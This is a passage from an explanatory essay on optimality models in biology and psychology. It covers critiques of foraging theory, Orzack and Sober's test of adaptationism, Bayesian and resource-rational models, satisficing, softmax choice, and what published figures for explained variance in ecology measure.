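Pierce and Ollason consider Cowie's experiment on great tits bad practice. When his first prediction was too short, Cowie added the energy costs of travelling and searching to his model. He accepted the better fit without measuring those costs experimentally. Pierce and Ollason compare such adjustments to the epicycles that astronomers added to circular orbits around the Earth, which gave accurate predictions from a wrong theory.

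Pierce and Ollason also write that no published test they knew of had unequivocally supported a foraging model, and that biologists should regard the hypotheses behind the models as provisionally disproved. But each prediction depends on several assumptions, and when it fails, researchers know that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. Pierce and Ollason accept this, and say that a defender who blames an assumption other than optimality must test alternative models to confirm that explanation. Defenders of optimality models say much the same, so the two sides disagree more about how often researchers run such tests than about whether they should.

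Finally, Pierce and Ollason call the argument that optimality models are useful guides to research "simply an excuse for failure". But Orzack and Sober think a foraging model that describes what an animal should do is worth having even if no animal does it, because it clarifies how selection works when food varies from place to place and over time.

### Orzack and Sober's test

In 1994, Orzack and Sober proposed treating optimality as a possible finding instead of an assumption. They first distinguished three claims about a trait: that selection played some role in its evolution, that selection was an important cause, and that selection is a sufficient explanation and the trait is "locally optimal" (the best of the available alternatives).

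Genetic drift, the random change in how common genetic variants are, shows how these claims differ. Let N be the effective size of the population and s the difference in fitness between two variants. Drift outweighs selection when 2Ns is much smaller than 1. If one variant has an advantage of 1 in 10,000, then 2Ns is 0.02 in a population of 100, and selection is present but makes almost no difference. In a population of a million, 2Ns is 200 and selection dominates. When 2Ns is about 1, selection is important, but a biologist who ignores drift will predict the wrong average.

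Genetics can also keep selection from giving every individual the best trait, even when selection is an important cause. Where malaria is common, for example, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant and one copy of the normal variant do best. But even if the two variants were equally common and mating were random, only half of all children would inherit one of each.

The test of a single trait has several steps.

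1. The researcher builds what Orzack and Sober call a censored model, in which selection is the only cause of change. It leaves out mutation, migration, drift and genetic obstacles, but keeps fixed features of the species, such as a wasp's need to be light enough to fly.
2. The model has to predict a number, and the researcher decides beforehand what will count as a miss. Selection is a sufficient explanation only if adding the other causes would not significantly improve the predictions.
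3. The researcher measures each individual, or each inbred strain, repeatedly and checks whether they all fit the prediction equally well.

| Result | What the researcher may conclude about selection |
|---|---|
| Wrong direction | It may have played some role |
| Right direction, wrong value | It was important |
| Right average, but individuals differ in how well they fit | It was important |
| Right value, and all individuals fit equally well | It is a sufficient explanation, and the trait is locally optimal |

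Correctly predicting the direction of an effect is not enough to show that a trait is optimal. It shows only which way selection has pushed the trait, which may have stopped well short of the optimum.

Individual differences matter because optimality models assume that selection removes inferior variants. If some individuals consistently do worse than others, something has kept selection from doing this. Defenders of these models can't dismiss the variation as irrelevant to fitness, as a biologist could with differences in the number of bristles on a fly, because they choose traits like foraging for their effect on fitness.

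The choice of statistic in the second step can determine whether the model passes. Chi-squared, a common test of fit, squares the difference between each observed and predicted number, then divides it by the predicted number. Hamilton's formula predicts no sons for a mother on her own, so a single son makes chi-squared infinite and the model fails. With the same data, the model could pass a test based on the correlation between predicted and observed sex ratios. Orzack and Sober admit that they have no general solution, and ask only that researchers state their test so that others can apply the same one.

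Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of studies, and the two sets that met their requirements gave different results. In a New Hampshire population of digger wasps, females dug nests and entered existing ones in the proportions the model predicted, and individual females did not differ significantly in their mix of the two. Orzack and Sober accept this as optimal behaviour, though the same model failed for wasps in Michigan. The other set covers the sex ratios of 12 strains of *Nasonia*. The models predicted the right direction for most strains but the wrong values, and they fitted some strains better than others, so selection was important but not sufficient to explain the ratios.

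The digger wasp result is weaker than it looks. A female makes only about 12 of these decisions in her life. If she has a 60 per cent chance of digging each time, she will usually dig between 5 and 9 times out of 12, so moderate differences between females are hard to detect. Under this test, a failure to find differences counts as support for optimality, so small samples favour the model. Orzack and Sober recognise this and recommend that all studies use similar numbers of individuals and of measurements per individual.

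Defenders often respond to a failed test by adding a constraint and calling the trait optimal "given the constraint". Orzack and Sober allow this if there is independent evidence for the constraint and the revised model fits all individuals equally well. Without such conditions, every animal counts as optimal given its limits. Gould and Lewontin would go further, because they regard a constraint as a rival explanation to selection rather than a part of the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way to test this dispute, by comparing related lineages with and without the constraint to see whether they evolved differently.

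### Objections to the test

Orzack and Sober hoped to settle whether adaptationism is correct by counting results across studies. They define adaptationism as the claim that selection is sufficient to explain most traits above the molecular level, and that these traits are locally optimal. They would consider it correct if 45 of 50 suitable studies found a trait to be optimal, and they thought biologists might complete such a count within about ten years. Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, points out that nobody had done so 28 years later, and argues that nobody could do so in a meaningful way.

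Brandon and Rausher (2017), in *Testing Adaptationism*, a comment first published in 1996, call both the definition of adaptationism and the test "seriously flawed". One of their points, as Zhang explains it, is that whether selection is sufficient to explain a trait can depend on the starting date. Suppose a population has three variants of a trait, chance eliminates the best one while it is still rare, and selection then spreads the second best. Selection fully explains what happened after the loss but not before it. Brandon and Rausher suggest starting from when all the relevant variants existed.

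Zhang replies that this makes the results impossible to add up, because Orzack and Sober would count models covering very different spans of time as one result each. In a laboratory population of the bacterium *E. coli*, the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen appeared around 2003. A model of its evolution would cover less than two decades, while a model of how the coelacanth's eyes adapted to the deep sea would cover about 200 million years.

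Zhang also doubts that anyone could draw a fair sample of traits. Biologists don't agree on whether eyes in different species are one trait or many, and they have never singled out most features of most organisms for study. If they sampled only the traits they had already studied, the tally would partly reflect their interests, since people who like apparent design tend to study traits that look well designed.

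These objections weaken the plan to add up results across traits much more than they do the test of a single trait, for which a researcher can state the period and the population.

Two philosophers question whether Orzack and Sober's test matters to most users of optimality models. Potochnik, in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, argues that biologists seldom mean that selection was the only important influence on a trait, and commonly make the weaker claim that the model represents selection's role accurately. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, distinguishes several positions that the debate mixes together. One can think that looking for adaptation is the best way to begin studying a trait without believing that most traits are optimal. If these are the claims biologists make, many of them can ignore the test's result. But some make stronger claims, as Thornhill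 and Alcock did about wasp sex ratios.

### The same dispute about Bayesian models

Cognitive scientists have had a very similar argument about Bayesian models, which predict people's judgements by working out the best inference from the information available. The model assigns each possible answer a prior, which is its probability before the evidence arrives. It then multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the answer were true, and rescales the results so they add up to one. This gives the probabilities an ideal reasoner would hold.

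Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, argued that Bayes' rule contains very little psychology. A model's substance lies in the modeller's choice of possible answers and priors, and modellers had seldom measured the environment to check those choices. Jones and Love objected to explaining behaviour from rational principles alone, not to Bayesian models as such, and wanted modellers to combine those principles with evidence about mental processes.

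In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis (2012) argued that modellers can adjust the prior, the likelihood and the payoff after seeing the data, until the ideal reasoner does whatever people do. They added that non-Bayesian models often predict the same behaviour, so a good fit is poor evidence that the mind is Bayesian.

The size–weight illusion shows how a Bayesian model can be adjusted to fit a result that seemed to contradict it. When people lift two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier. Suppose both weigh 500 grams, and someone expects 700 from the larger and 300 from the smaller. A simple Bayesian model that averages the expected and sensed weights would estimate 600 and 400 grams, so the larger should feel heavier. Brayanov and Smith (2010) therefore called the illusion "anti-Bayesian". Peters, Ma and Shams (2016) then derived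 it from a Bayesian model in which the person also infers which object is denser.

This fits the pattern that Gould and Lewontin criticised, but the repair has some independent support. Peters, Balzer and Shams (2015) had weighed everyday objects and measured their volume, and found that among man-made objects that people can lift, smaller ones tend to be denser.

Griffiths, Chater, Norris and Pouget (2012) replied to Bowers and Davis in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs* by distinguishing the Bayesian framework from the models researchers build within it. They argued that an experiment can refute a model, but that scientists judge a framework by whether it keeps producing good models and by comparison with other frameworks, which they said Bowers and Davis had not offered. They also denied that many Bayesians believe people are optimal, and said the models are meant to explain why people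 think as they do by identifying the problem their thinking solves.

This is close to Maynard Smith's position and has the same drawback. Bowers and Davis replied that many papers appear to claim that people are nearly optimal, or that the brain carries out Bayesian calculations. They added that if Bayesians mean only the weaker claim, many readers have missed the point.

Orzack and Sober's demand for data on individuals also applies to studies of human prediction. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked people to predict quantities such as how long a man of a given age would live or how much money a film would make. They took the priors from real records, as Jones and Love later recommended, and the typical answers across many people came close to the Bayesian ones. But Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) showed that the group could have done as well if each person had remembered only two examples,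 and that this explanation fitted the spread of the answers better. The individuals' predictions were therefore probably not close to optimal.

### False, unfalsifiable or uninformative

Critics often conflate three charges against optimality models: that they are false, that they are unfalsifiable and that they are uninformative. Different evidence is relevant to each charge.

The charge of falsehood applies to particular models, and it is supported when a prediction fails even though its inputs were measured independently. There is plenty of such evidence, including the low number of quantitative fits in foraging studies and the partial preferences that contradict the prey model. But Stephens points out that modellers had reasons to expect this pattern. The two predictions that held almost everywhere, longer stays after longer travel and a preference for more profitable prey, also hold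 under most changes to a model's assumptions. The prey model's all-or-nothing prediction is among the most sensitive to such changes, so its failure refutes only the simplest version of that model.

To judge whether optimality models are unfalsifiable, one would have to look at what researchers did after each failed prediction, because counting the failures isn't enough. One would check whether they measured the new constraint separately, whether the revised model predicted anything new that could have been wrong, and whether anyone ever gave up on an adaptive explanation. Cowie's study does badly by this standard and the work on ants does well, but two examples don't establish which is typical. It would also help to know how restrictive a model is, meaning how many conceivable patterns of behaviour it rules out before anyone collects data.

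A model can be true and testable but still uninformative if it predicts only what everyone already expected. In 1987, two reviewers disagreed about whether this was the case for foraging theory. Russell Gray wrote that optimality models "weigh like a nightmare on the brain of the living", while Thomas Schoener thought tests had often verified foraging theory. Gray's own survey showed that animals preferred more profitable prey in over 75 per cent of the relevant studies, but he dismissed the prediction as trivially obvious. Schoener replied that before foraging theory, ecologists had mainly argued about whether animals were selective at all.

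Schoener has a point, because many results seem obvious once one knows them. A better test would be to ask people who have never heard of the theory to predict the results, or to see whether a crude rule such as "take the biggest item" does as well on the same data. The prey model's record still gives Gray some support, because its most successful prediction is its least surprising one. Most people would be surprised by its claim that a food's place in the diet doesn't depend on how common that food is. The results on that claim are mixed, although Stephens thinks the better studies tend to support it. Gray's charge is much weaker against sex-ratio theory, which correctly predicted an effect nobody had looked for in *Nasonia* females that lay on two pupae.

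## The case for modelling agents with limited time, knowledge and computation

The marginal value theorem assumes a forager that knows how fast the food in every patch will dwindle and how long every journey will take. Defenders and critics of optimality models have mostly argued about how closely animals resemble this forager. A third group of researchers would change the agent in the model, because they think animals and people are well adapted to their surroundings but have to choose before they know everything, and that choosing takes time and effort.

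### Taking the first option that is good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people perform the calculations of economic theory when they make choices of any complexity. He proposed a simpler procedure in which a person sets an aspiration level (the lowest payoff that would satisfy them), looks at the options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. The level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they aren't. Simon soon named this procedure satisficing.

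One of his examples is a house seller who must accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives. Her best rule is to accept any offer above the average price she can expect if she refuses it and keeps choosing optimally. Suppose four offers will come, one a day, each equally likely to fall anywhere between $100,000 and $200,000. She will have to take the last one if she refuses the others, and it averages $150,000, so on the third day she should accept anything above that. Working backwards, her minimum should be $162,500 on the second day and about $169,500 on the first. With these minimums, the house sells for about $174,200 on average.

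A satisficing seller who takes the first offer above $160,000, or the fourth if none reaches it, gets about $173,500, which is within half a per cent of the optimum. If she holds out for $190,000 instead, she gets about $162,200. So satisficing does nearly as well as optimising if the aspiration level is roughly right. Simon's seller starts with a high aspiration level and adjusts it as offers come in. She doesn't need to know the odds of each possible offer on every remaining day, as the full calculation requires.

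The reduction is much larger in chess. Simon estimated that the next 16 moves from a middle-game position, eight by each player, could go about 10²⁴ ways. When he looked for a clearly won position instead of the best move, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two such positions.

Satisficing also produces variation that textbook optimisation would not. Two shoppers with identical tastes can leave the same shop with different goods because they started at opposite ends of the shelf. But Simon admitted that a theory often can't predict which option people take unless it also predicts the order in which they look at the options.

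### Simple rules and the places where they work

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed Simon's idea into the theory of ecological rationality, which holds that people use simple rules that suit particular environments. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues describe two of these rules in *The roots of rationality*. With "take-the-best", a person decides using only the most reliable cue. With "tallying", they count the cues in favour of each option, giving every cue equal weight.

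Suppose a traveller judges two restaurants by three cues: local customers, a short menu and clean windows. The first restaurant is full of locals, but the second has the shorter menu and the cleaner windows. If the cues deserve weights of 4, 2 and 1, the locals outweigh the other two cues combined, so take-the-best picks the same restaurant as a full weighing of the evidence would, while tallying picks the other. If the weights are 4, 3 and 3, the second restaurant is the better choice, and only tallying picks it.

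In the first environment, a traveller loses nothing by ignoring two of the three cues. She might do better than someone who weighs all three, because weights estimated from a few bad dinners are unreliable. Similarly, the fig wasps' habit of laying sons first works well in ordinary figs but not in overcrowded ones.

Ecological rationality therefore predicts where behaviour will come close to the optimum and where it will go wrong. To test this, a researcher must say in advance which rule people will use. But Lieder and Griffiths (2020) complain in *Resource-rational analysis* that psychologists have proposed so many heuristics (quick, fallible rules) that it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation.

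### Subtracting the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths propose to derive the rule instead of picking it from a list. A resource-rational agent uses whichever rule h, among those its brain can run, gives the highest value of

E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of running h]

The first term is the expected payoff from the decision the rule produces. The second is the expected value of what the agent could otherwise have done with the time and mental resources the rule uses. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, development and learning have mostly found good rules already, so people can use them without solving the equation in their heads.

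The approach offers an explanation for the well-known tendency of people and other animals to choose each of two options about as often as it is rewarded, instead of always choosing the one rewarded more often. Suppose a left-hand lamp lights on 70 per cent of trials and a right-hand lamp on the rest, and each correct guess earns a point. Always guessing left would earn 0.7 points a trial on average, but guessing left 70 per cent of the time would earn only 0.58.

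Someone who recalled one past trial before each guess, and guessed the same outcome, would behave in exactly this way. Recalling more trials would improve the guesses but take more effort. In the table, the person recalls an odd number of random past trials and guesses the most common outcome among them.

| Trials recalled | Guesses left | Points per guess | Net of 0.02 per memory | Net of 0.01 per memory |
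|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.580 | **0.560** | 0.570 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.614 | 0.554 | 0.584 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.635 | 0.535 | **0.585** |
| 7 | 87% | 0.650 | 0.510 | 0.580 |

If each past trial recalled takes 0.02 points off the score, the best policy is to recall only one, because recalling more would improve the guesses too little to justify the effort. The apparent mistake results from that policy. This explanation assumes that the person recalls past trials before every guess. Someone who had noticed that the left lamp lights more often could guess left every time with no effort.

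### Softmax choice

Researchers often want to allow for errors without modelling where the errors come from. The usual tool is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(β × vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β × vⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the value of option i, the sum runs over all options, and β sets how strongly choice depends on value. For two options whose values differ by one unit, the formula gives the following:

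| β | Chooses the better option | Chooses the worse option | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.007 |

At β = 0 the agent ignores value, and as β grows it approaches a perfect maximiser. In between, the more value a mistake loses, the less often the agent makes it. β also depends on the units of value, so an experimenter who switches from pounds to pence has to divide it by 100 to describe the same behaviour.

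The resource-rational objective can also yield softmax. Suppose an agent choosing among n options starts with equal probabilities and incurs a penalty for departing from them of (1/β) × Σ pᵢ ln(n pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of choosing option i. Softmax gives the probabilities that maximise expected value minus this penalty. With β = 1 and two options worth 1 and 0, an agent that always takes the better option scores 1 − 0.69, or 0.31. One that chooses either option with equal probability scores 0.50, and the softmax agent scores 0.62. This makes softmax a reasonable model of limited agents, provided that the penalty accurately represents the burden of thinking.

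The softmax rule has a known flaw in how it handles duplicate options. It predicts that a commuter who values a train and a bus equally will take each half the time. If the company adds a second, identical bus, the rule counts it as a third option and predicts that the train's share will fall to a third, even though the choice between bus and train hasn't changed.

Softmax errors need not average out, either. In the patch habitat with 10 minutes of travel, leaving five minutes early reduces the intake rate by 11 per cent, but leaving five minutes late reduces it by only 4 per cent. If a softmax forager with β = 5 can stay for 5, 10 or 15 minutes, it will leave early 13 per cent of the time and late 33 per cent. Its average stay is about 11 minutes, so an observer could mistake random error for a consistent preference for staying.

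Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey extended this kind of choice to games in 1995. In the usual form of their quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses by softmax, valuing each option at its expected payoff against the other players' error-prone choices. Suppose Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Bob wins 1 if the coins differ. Ann wins 1 if both show tails and 4 if both show heads.

In the Nash equilibrium Ann shows heads half the time, because Bob could exploit any other mix. Bob shows heads 20 per cent of the time, which makes Ann's two options equally good. Oddly, the size of Ann's prize for heads doesn't affect how often she shows heads in this equilibrium, though it does in the quantal response equilibrium. At β = 1 Ann shows heads 72 per cent of the time and Bob 39 per cent. At β = 5 the figures are 63 and 22 per cent, and as β rises further they approach the Nash values.

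### Foragers that predict badly

When ecologists model many different animals competing for food, they cannot calculate the best patch for each animal, because it depends on what all the others will do over the coming days. Railsback, in *Suboptimal foraging theory* (2022), argues that modellers should then still assume that animals seek fitness, but not require them to find the maximum.

He starts from a model simple enough to optimise. Foragers choose daily among five patches for 10 days. The first is a refuge without food. The chances of finding food and of surviving the day are 20 and 95 per cent in the second patch, 35 and 85 per cent in the third, 35 and 75 per cent in the fourth, and 50 and 60 per cent in the fifth. The daily risks compound, so a forager that spent all 10 days in the second patch would have about a 60 per cent chance of escaping predators, compared with about 20 per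 cent in the third.

Mangel and Clark calculated the best sequence of patches in 1986. Railsback's foragers use a much cruder method. Each assumes that conditions will never change and that it will stay in its chosen patch until day 10. Both assumptions can be wrong, but the forager chooses again every morning. The results are very close to the optimum. Foragers begin in the third patch and move to safer ones unless they have been unlucky in finding food.

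Railsback then added competition, so that each catch lowers the next forager's chance of food in that patch by 1 per cent. The same decision method still works, and some foragers now use the fourth patch, which they had no reason to do while the third offered equal food at less risk. He argues that such models are better because they can include what optimisation models leave out. For example, optimisation models often assume that an animal starves only once its reserves fall below a fixed level. If the risk of starvation instead rises gradually as reserves fall, simulated animals can cut their feeding further and hide when predators are numerous.

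Researchers can check the model's agreement with the optimum only where they can calculate the optimum. In harder cases, they have to test the model against data from real animals. Railsback reports that models of trout and salmon, built to help decide questions such as how much water dams should release, reproduced the fish's observed responses to competition, temperature and predators. These results are encouraging, but most of the tests come from his own group, and reproducing a pattern tests whether a model predicts the direction of a response more than whether it predicts the size.

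### Robust satisficing in patches

Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*, make a bolder claim, that satisficing predicts how long animals stay in patches better than rate maximisation does. Their forager needs some minimum amount of energy, G, in the t minutes it has left. It estimates that its present patch will yield g₀ units a minute and the next patch g₁, and moving costs c units. It doesn't know how wrong its estimates are. It therefore picks the option whose estimate could be furthest out, in percentage terms, before it would go short:

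tolerable error if it stays = 1 − G / (g₀t)

tolerable error if it moves = 1 − (G + c) / (g₁t)

Suppose a forager has 100 minutes left. Its present patch yields 2 units a minute and the next should yield 2.5, but moving uses up 20 units. Moving should bring a net 230 units and staying 200, so a rate maximiser moves. A robust satisficer chooses the option whose yield can fall furthest below the estimate and still meet its need. If it needs 50 units, it stays, because the yield can be 75 per cent below the estimate if it stays but only 72 per cent if it moves. If it needs 100 units, the limits are 50 per cent for staying and 52 per cent for moving, so it moves.

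The two models therefore disagree only when the current patch is worse than average, plenty of time remains and the forager's needs are modest. Carmel and Ben-Haim found 26 studies that compared actual stays with the marginal value theorem's predictions, most of them from Nonacs's survey. The animals stayed longer than predicted in 19 studies and as long as predicted in 4, while the other 3 studies contradicted both models. The 19 include Cowie's study of great tits, whose average stay was longer than predicted in 7 experiments and close to the prediction in 5.

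The comparison depends on the animals' minimum needs, though, which nobody had measured. Carmel and Ben-Haim infer that needs were modest because some animals had unlimited food outside the trials, others stayed at 80 to 90 per cent of their normal weight, and none died. This shows that the animals got enough to live on, but not that their needs were below the point at which a forager should move according to the model, which is 80 units in the example above.

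The conditions also conflict, because an animal that has to last longer normally needs more food. In the example, the rate maximiser leaves a patch when the yield falls to 2.3 units a minute, and the robust satisficer stays until it falls to about 1.8. With 1,000 minutes left and a need of 500 units, they leave at 2.48 and 2.40. So if needs grow in proportion to time, the long stays that the model is meant to explain become shorter when plenty of time remains.

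The 19 studies are evidence against exact rate maximisation, but they don't single out robust satisficing, because a softmax forager can also stay too long on average. A more specific test would vary the animals' needs, since robust satisficing predicts that a hungrier forager will leave sooner.

### Whether this is still optimisation

Nonacs and Dill (1993), in *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?*, had argued that no such test was possible. They were replying to the ecologist David Ward, who had proposed satisficing as an alternative to optimal foraging. They wrote that every living animal satisfices if the term means doing enough to survive and reproduce. If it means using a quick rule because time is short, they argued, the best quick rule is the optimum under a time limit.

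Ward cited Nonacs and Dill's ants as satisficers, animals that settle for enough, because colonies grew about as well on half-strength food as on full-strength food. But the ants preferred the stronger food when they could choose. When Nonacs and Dill made the richer patch dangerous, the difference in calories between the patches did not significantly predict which one the ants used, but the difference in expected colony growth accounted for 82 per cent of the variation. The ants used both patches equally at about the point where the extra growth from the better food made up for the workers lost in fetching it, a balance that satisficing gives no reason to expect.

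Carmel and Ben-Haim's satisficing model is testable, despite the charge that satisficing is not, and it failed in several studies. They also concede that their forager optimises in a sense, by trading energy against robustness. Their dispute with the rate maximisers is therefore about what counts as the payoff.

Nonacs and Dill's point about quick rules is harder to answer, but it assumes that the animal has the best rule available. They argue that animals with a better rule would soon displace those with a poor one, which is plausible for choices that a species faces constantly. Simon had already granted that one could calculate how persistent an organism ought to be if it knew the costs of searching, but he argued that it generally doesn't know them. Bhui and colleagues describe a further problem. An agent that works out how much to think must first decide how much to think about that,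 and so on without end, so at some point it has to rely on a rule it has not optimised.

The two views can also predict different behaviour. An optimising house seller raises her price as soon as she learns that ten more offers are coming instead of three. A satisficer whose aspiration level follows experience raises it only after good offers have arrived.

### Parameters that can fit anything

Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) argue in *As-if behavioral economics* that many models of departures from rationality are unrealistic, although the economists who build them claim to be more realistic than their predecessors. These models keep the old formula and add parameters to fit people's choices. In prospect theory, for example, people judge gains and losses from a reference point and misweight probabilities. To choose a gamble this way, a person would have to transform every payoff and probability,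 then multiply and add, which is more arithmetic than the model the theory replaced required. Berg and Gigerenzer conclude that such theories are also as-if models, and almost surely wrong about the mental process behind people's choices.

The same criticism applies to softmax, since nobody supposes that shoppers compute exponentials. It applies only partly to resource-rational models. The rule derived in such a model is a claim about what the mind does, and researchers can test it using reaction times and patterns of error, but the assumption that this rule is the best one available is as-if.

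Pierce and Ollason complain that a modeller can make any behaviour look optimal. Bhui and colleagues also mention this concern, which applies to resource-rational models too. In the lamp table, for example, a modeller can set the cost of a memory at 0.02 points if people guess left 70 per cent of the time, or at 0.01 if they guess left 84 per cent of the time. Either way the guesses come out as optimal, but the cost doesn't explain them because the modeller chose it to fit them.

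Quantal response equilibrium has the same weakness in its general form. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok proved in 2008 that the theory can fit any behaviour in any single game if the modeller may choose the distribution of errors freely. The softmax version with one positive β is stricter, because it never predicts that an agent will choose a worse option more often than a better one.

A modeller can make the cost informative by fitting it once and then holding it fixed. Suppose people guess left 70 per cent of the time, which suggests a cost of 0.02 points per memory. If the experimenter doubles the prize and recalling a memory takes the same effort as before, the cost of each memory halves relative to the prize. The model then predicts that people will recall five trials and guess left 84 per cent of the time. If they still guess left only 70 per cent of the time, that is evidence against the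 explanation.

Some resource-rational predictions have failed such comparisons. In experiments where people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving and earn points for speed as well as accuracy, modellers can calculate how much evidence a person should gather before answering. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more than this. Under their procedure, researchers revise the assumed costs after such a failure and try again, which could become the endless adjustment that critics of optimality complain about. But researchers can also stop and accept a large discrepancy once they have modelled the constraints as accurately as the evidence allows.

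## What the published figures for explained variance measure

The size of the gap between a model and observed behaviour depends on the measure used, which is usually explained variance. The best-known figure comes from *How much variance can be explained by ecologists and evolutionary biologists?* (Møller and Jennions, 2002), which estimated that the main factor of interest in a study explains 2.51 to 5.42 per cent of the variance on average, depending on the analysis. This figure doesn't measure how badly animals fit optimality models, because much of the research behind it has nothing to do with optimal behaviour.

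### One factor pooled across many systems

Møller and Jennions carried out a meta-analysis of 43 meta-analyses published by other researchers. These gave 93 average effects as correlations (r) and 136 as Hedges' d or g, which measure the difference between two groups in standard deviations. If fertilised plants average 60 centimetres, unfertilised plants average 50, and heights within each group have a standard deviation of 20, d is 0.5. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for explained variance fell between 1.99 and 7.05 per cent. Key factors explained the most variance in physiological ecology, less in ecology and the least in evolutionary studies.

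The range is less certain than its decimal places make it look. Møller and Jennions give average correlations of 0.180 to 0.193, which square to 3.2 and 3.7 per cent. They also give average group differences of 0.631 to 0.721 standard deviations. The usual conversion for groups of equal size, r² = d²/(d² + 4), gives 9 and 11.5 per cent, which are higher than all the confidence intervals. The headline range may therefore be too low for experiments that compare two groups, though even 11.5 per cent would leave most of the variance unexplained.

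One factor in these meta-analyses is extra carbon dioxide in the air around plants, and researchers who test whether it increases growth have usually not calculated an optimum for the plant. Even when the factor comes from an optimality model, r² measures only how closely behaviour follows the factor. If foragers left patches sooner after longer journeys, travel time might explain 60 per cent of the variance in how long they stayed, but the marginal value theorem would still be wrong, because it predicts longer stays after longer journeys.

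### Every factor within one study

A year later, Peek, Leffler and colleagues (2003), in *How Much Variance is Explained by Ecologists?*, put the explained share at about half. They collected 1,137 error terms from 181 papers published in five journals in 2001. They divided each error term, which is the variation left over after fitting a statistical model, by the total variation in the data. They counted every factor in an analysis, statistically significant or not. To stop papers with many analyses from dominating, they drew one analysis at random from each paper, took a weighted average and repeated this 1,000 times. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the unexplained share was 45 to 63 per cent.

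Peek and colleagues had expected researchers to explain more variance under controlled conditions than in the field. Controlled experiments left the smallest share unexplained, 43 per cent, compared with about 49 per cent for field observations, but the differences were not statistically significant.

This figure doesn't measure the fit of optimality models either. Only 29 of the 181 papers were in behavioural ecology. The rest covered other subjects, including isotopes in New Zealand mistletoes and pollutants in plankton.

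The figure of one half is also inflated, because researchers calculated R² from the same data they used to fit their models. Adding a factor to a model can only raise R² on those data, even if the factor is useless. The median sample size in Peek and colleagues' survey was 25, and in a regression with 25 observations, six columns of random numbers would explain 25 per cent of the variance on average. To reduce this problem, Peek and colleagues gave larger analyses more weight, but this does not remove it. Clark (2019) notes in *Model fitting in ecology* that more complex models often perform worse outside the conditions in which researchers fitted them. Ecologists could therefore account for half of the variation after fitting their models, but would probably predict less of it in a new study.

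Later surveys of reported R² have the same limitation. Low-Décarie, Chivers and Granados (2014), in *Rising complexity and falling explanatory power in ecology*, analysed more than 18,000 articles and found that reported R² fell steadily. According to the news story *Is ecology explaining less and less*, the average fell from about 0.7 in 1980 to just under 0.5 in 2010. The blog Ecological Rants questioned whether such statistics could show that ecology's explanatory power is declining. R² might fall for a good reason, for instance because in larger samples irrelevant factors are less likely to appear to explain variation.

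### Why one figure is ten times the other

Peek and colleagues argue that Møller and Jennions measured the "universality of single factor effects", meaning how consistently one factor has the same effect in different places and species. One of the 43 meta-analyses pooled the effects of carbon dioxide on plants from coniferous forests to the tropics. If a factor helps some species and harms others, its effects partly cancel when averaged. Suppose one study finds a correlation of 0.7 and another finds −0.3. The factor explains 49 per cent of the variance in the first study and 9 per cent in the second, an average of 29 per cent. But the average correlation is 0.2, and squaring that gives only 4 per cent.

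Results in this field vary a great deal. *Heterogeneity in ecological and evolutionary meta-analyses* (2016) reports a median I² of 84.67 per cent, based on 86 studies. I² is the share of the variation among results that comes from real differences between studies rather than from sampling chance. Values above 75 per cent are high by a widely used benchmark. The 86 studies may not be typical, because fewer than 40 per cent of the 325 meta-analyses surveyed had reported total heterogeneity.

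Elliott-Graves, in *Ecological Complexity*, argues that ecological systems are difficult to study because they vary in this way, behaving differently from place to place and over time. Lin and Wiegand (2023), in *Low R2 in ecology*, trace low R² partly to diversity among individuals, which would limit explained variance even within a single study.

I² doesn't show how far apart the results are. If true correlations have a standard deviation of 0.1 across studies and sampling error has one of 0.04, I² is 86 per cent. It is also 86 per cent if the two figures are 0.5 and 0.2. To work out how much variance pooling hides, one needs the spread itself, because

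average of r² = (average of r)² + variance of r

With an average correlation of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.3 across studies, the factor explains about 13 per cent of the variance in a typical study, although squaring the average correlation gives under 4 per cent. For the factor to explain 50 per cent, the standard deviation would have to be 0.68, which is hardly credible because many studies would have to find very strong effects in opposite directions. Pooling can explain part of the gap between 4 and 50 per cent, but much of it must come from how many factors each team counted and from fitting, which inflates the explained variance. For example, ten uncorrelated factors that each explain 5 per cent of the variance together explain half.

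The low figure is therefore a good reason to doubt that any one factor has a large and consistent effect across nature. The high figure suggests that researchers who study a single system, and include every factor they think matters, can explain much of its variation. We can't tell from either figure whether animals behave optimally.

### Small samples and publication bias

Møller and Jennions calculated that a single study needs 207 observations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.193, the average effect from meta-analyses. Peek and colleagues mistakenly objected that, because the average came from meta-analyses, the sample sizes from such a calculation refer to the number of meta-analyses. A study of a stronger effect does need fewer observations, but 25 give an 80 per cent chance of detection only if the factor explains about 29 per cent of the variance. For a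 correlation of 0.193, 25 observations give about a 15 per cent chance.

Later evidence supports Møller and Jennions on this point. In *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude (Type M)* (2023), Yang, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues, including Jennions, reanalysed 87 meta-analyses containing 17,638 effects from 4,250 studies. They estimated that the average study had a 23 per cent chance of detecting the effect it tested for. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish significant results more often or sooner than others, lowered the estimate to 15 per cent.

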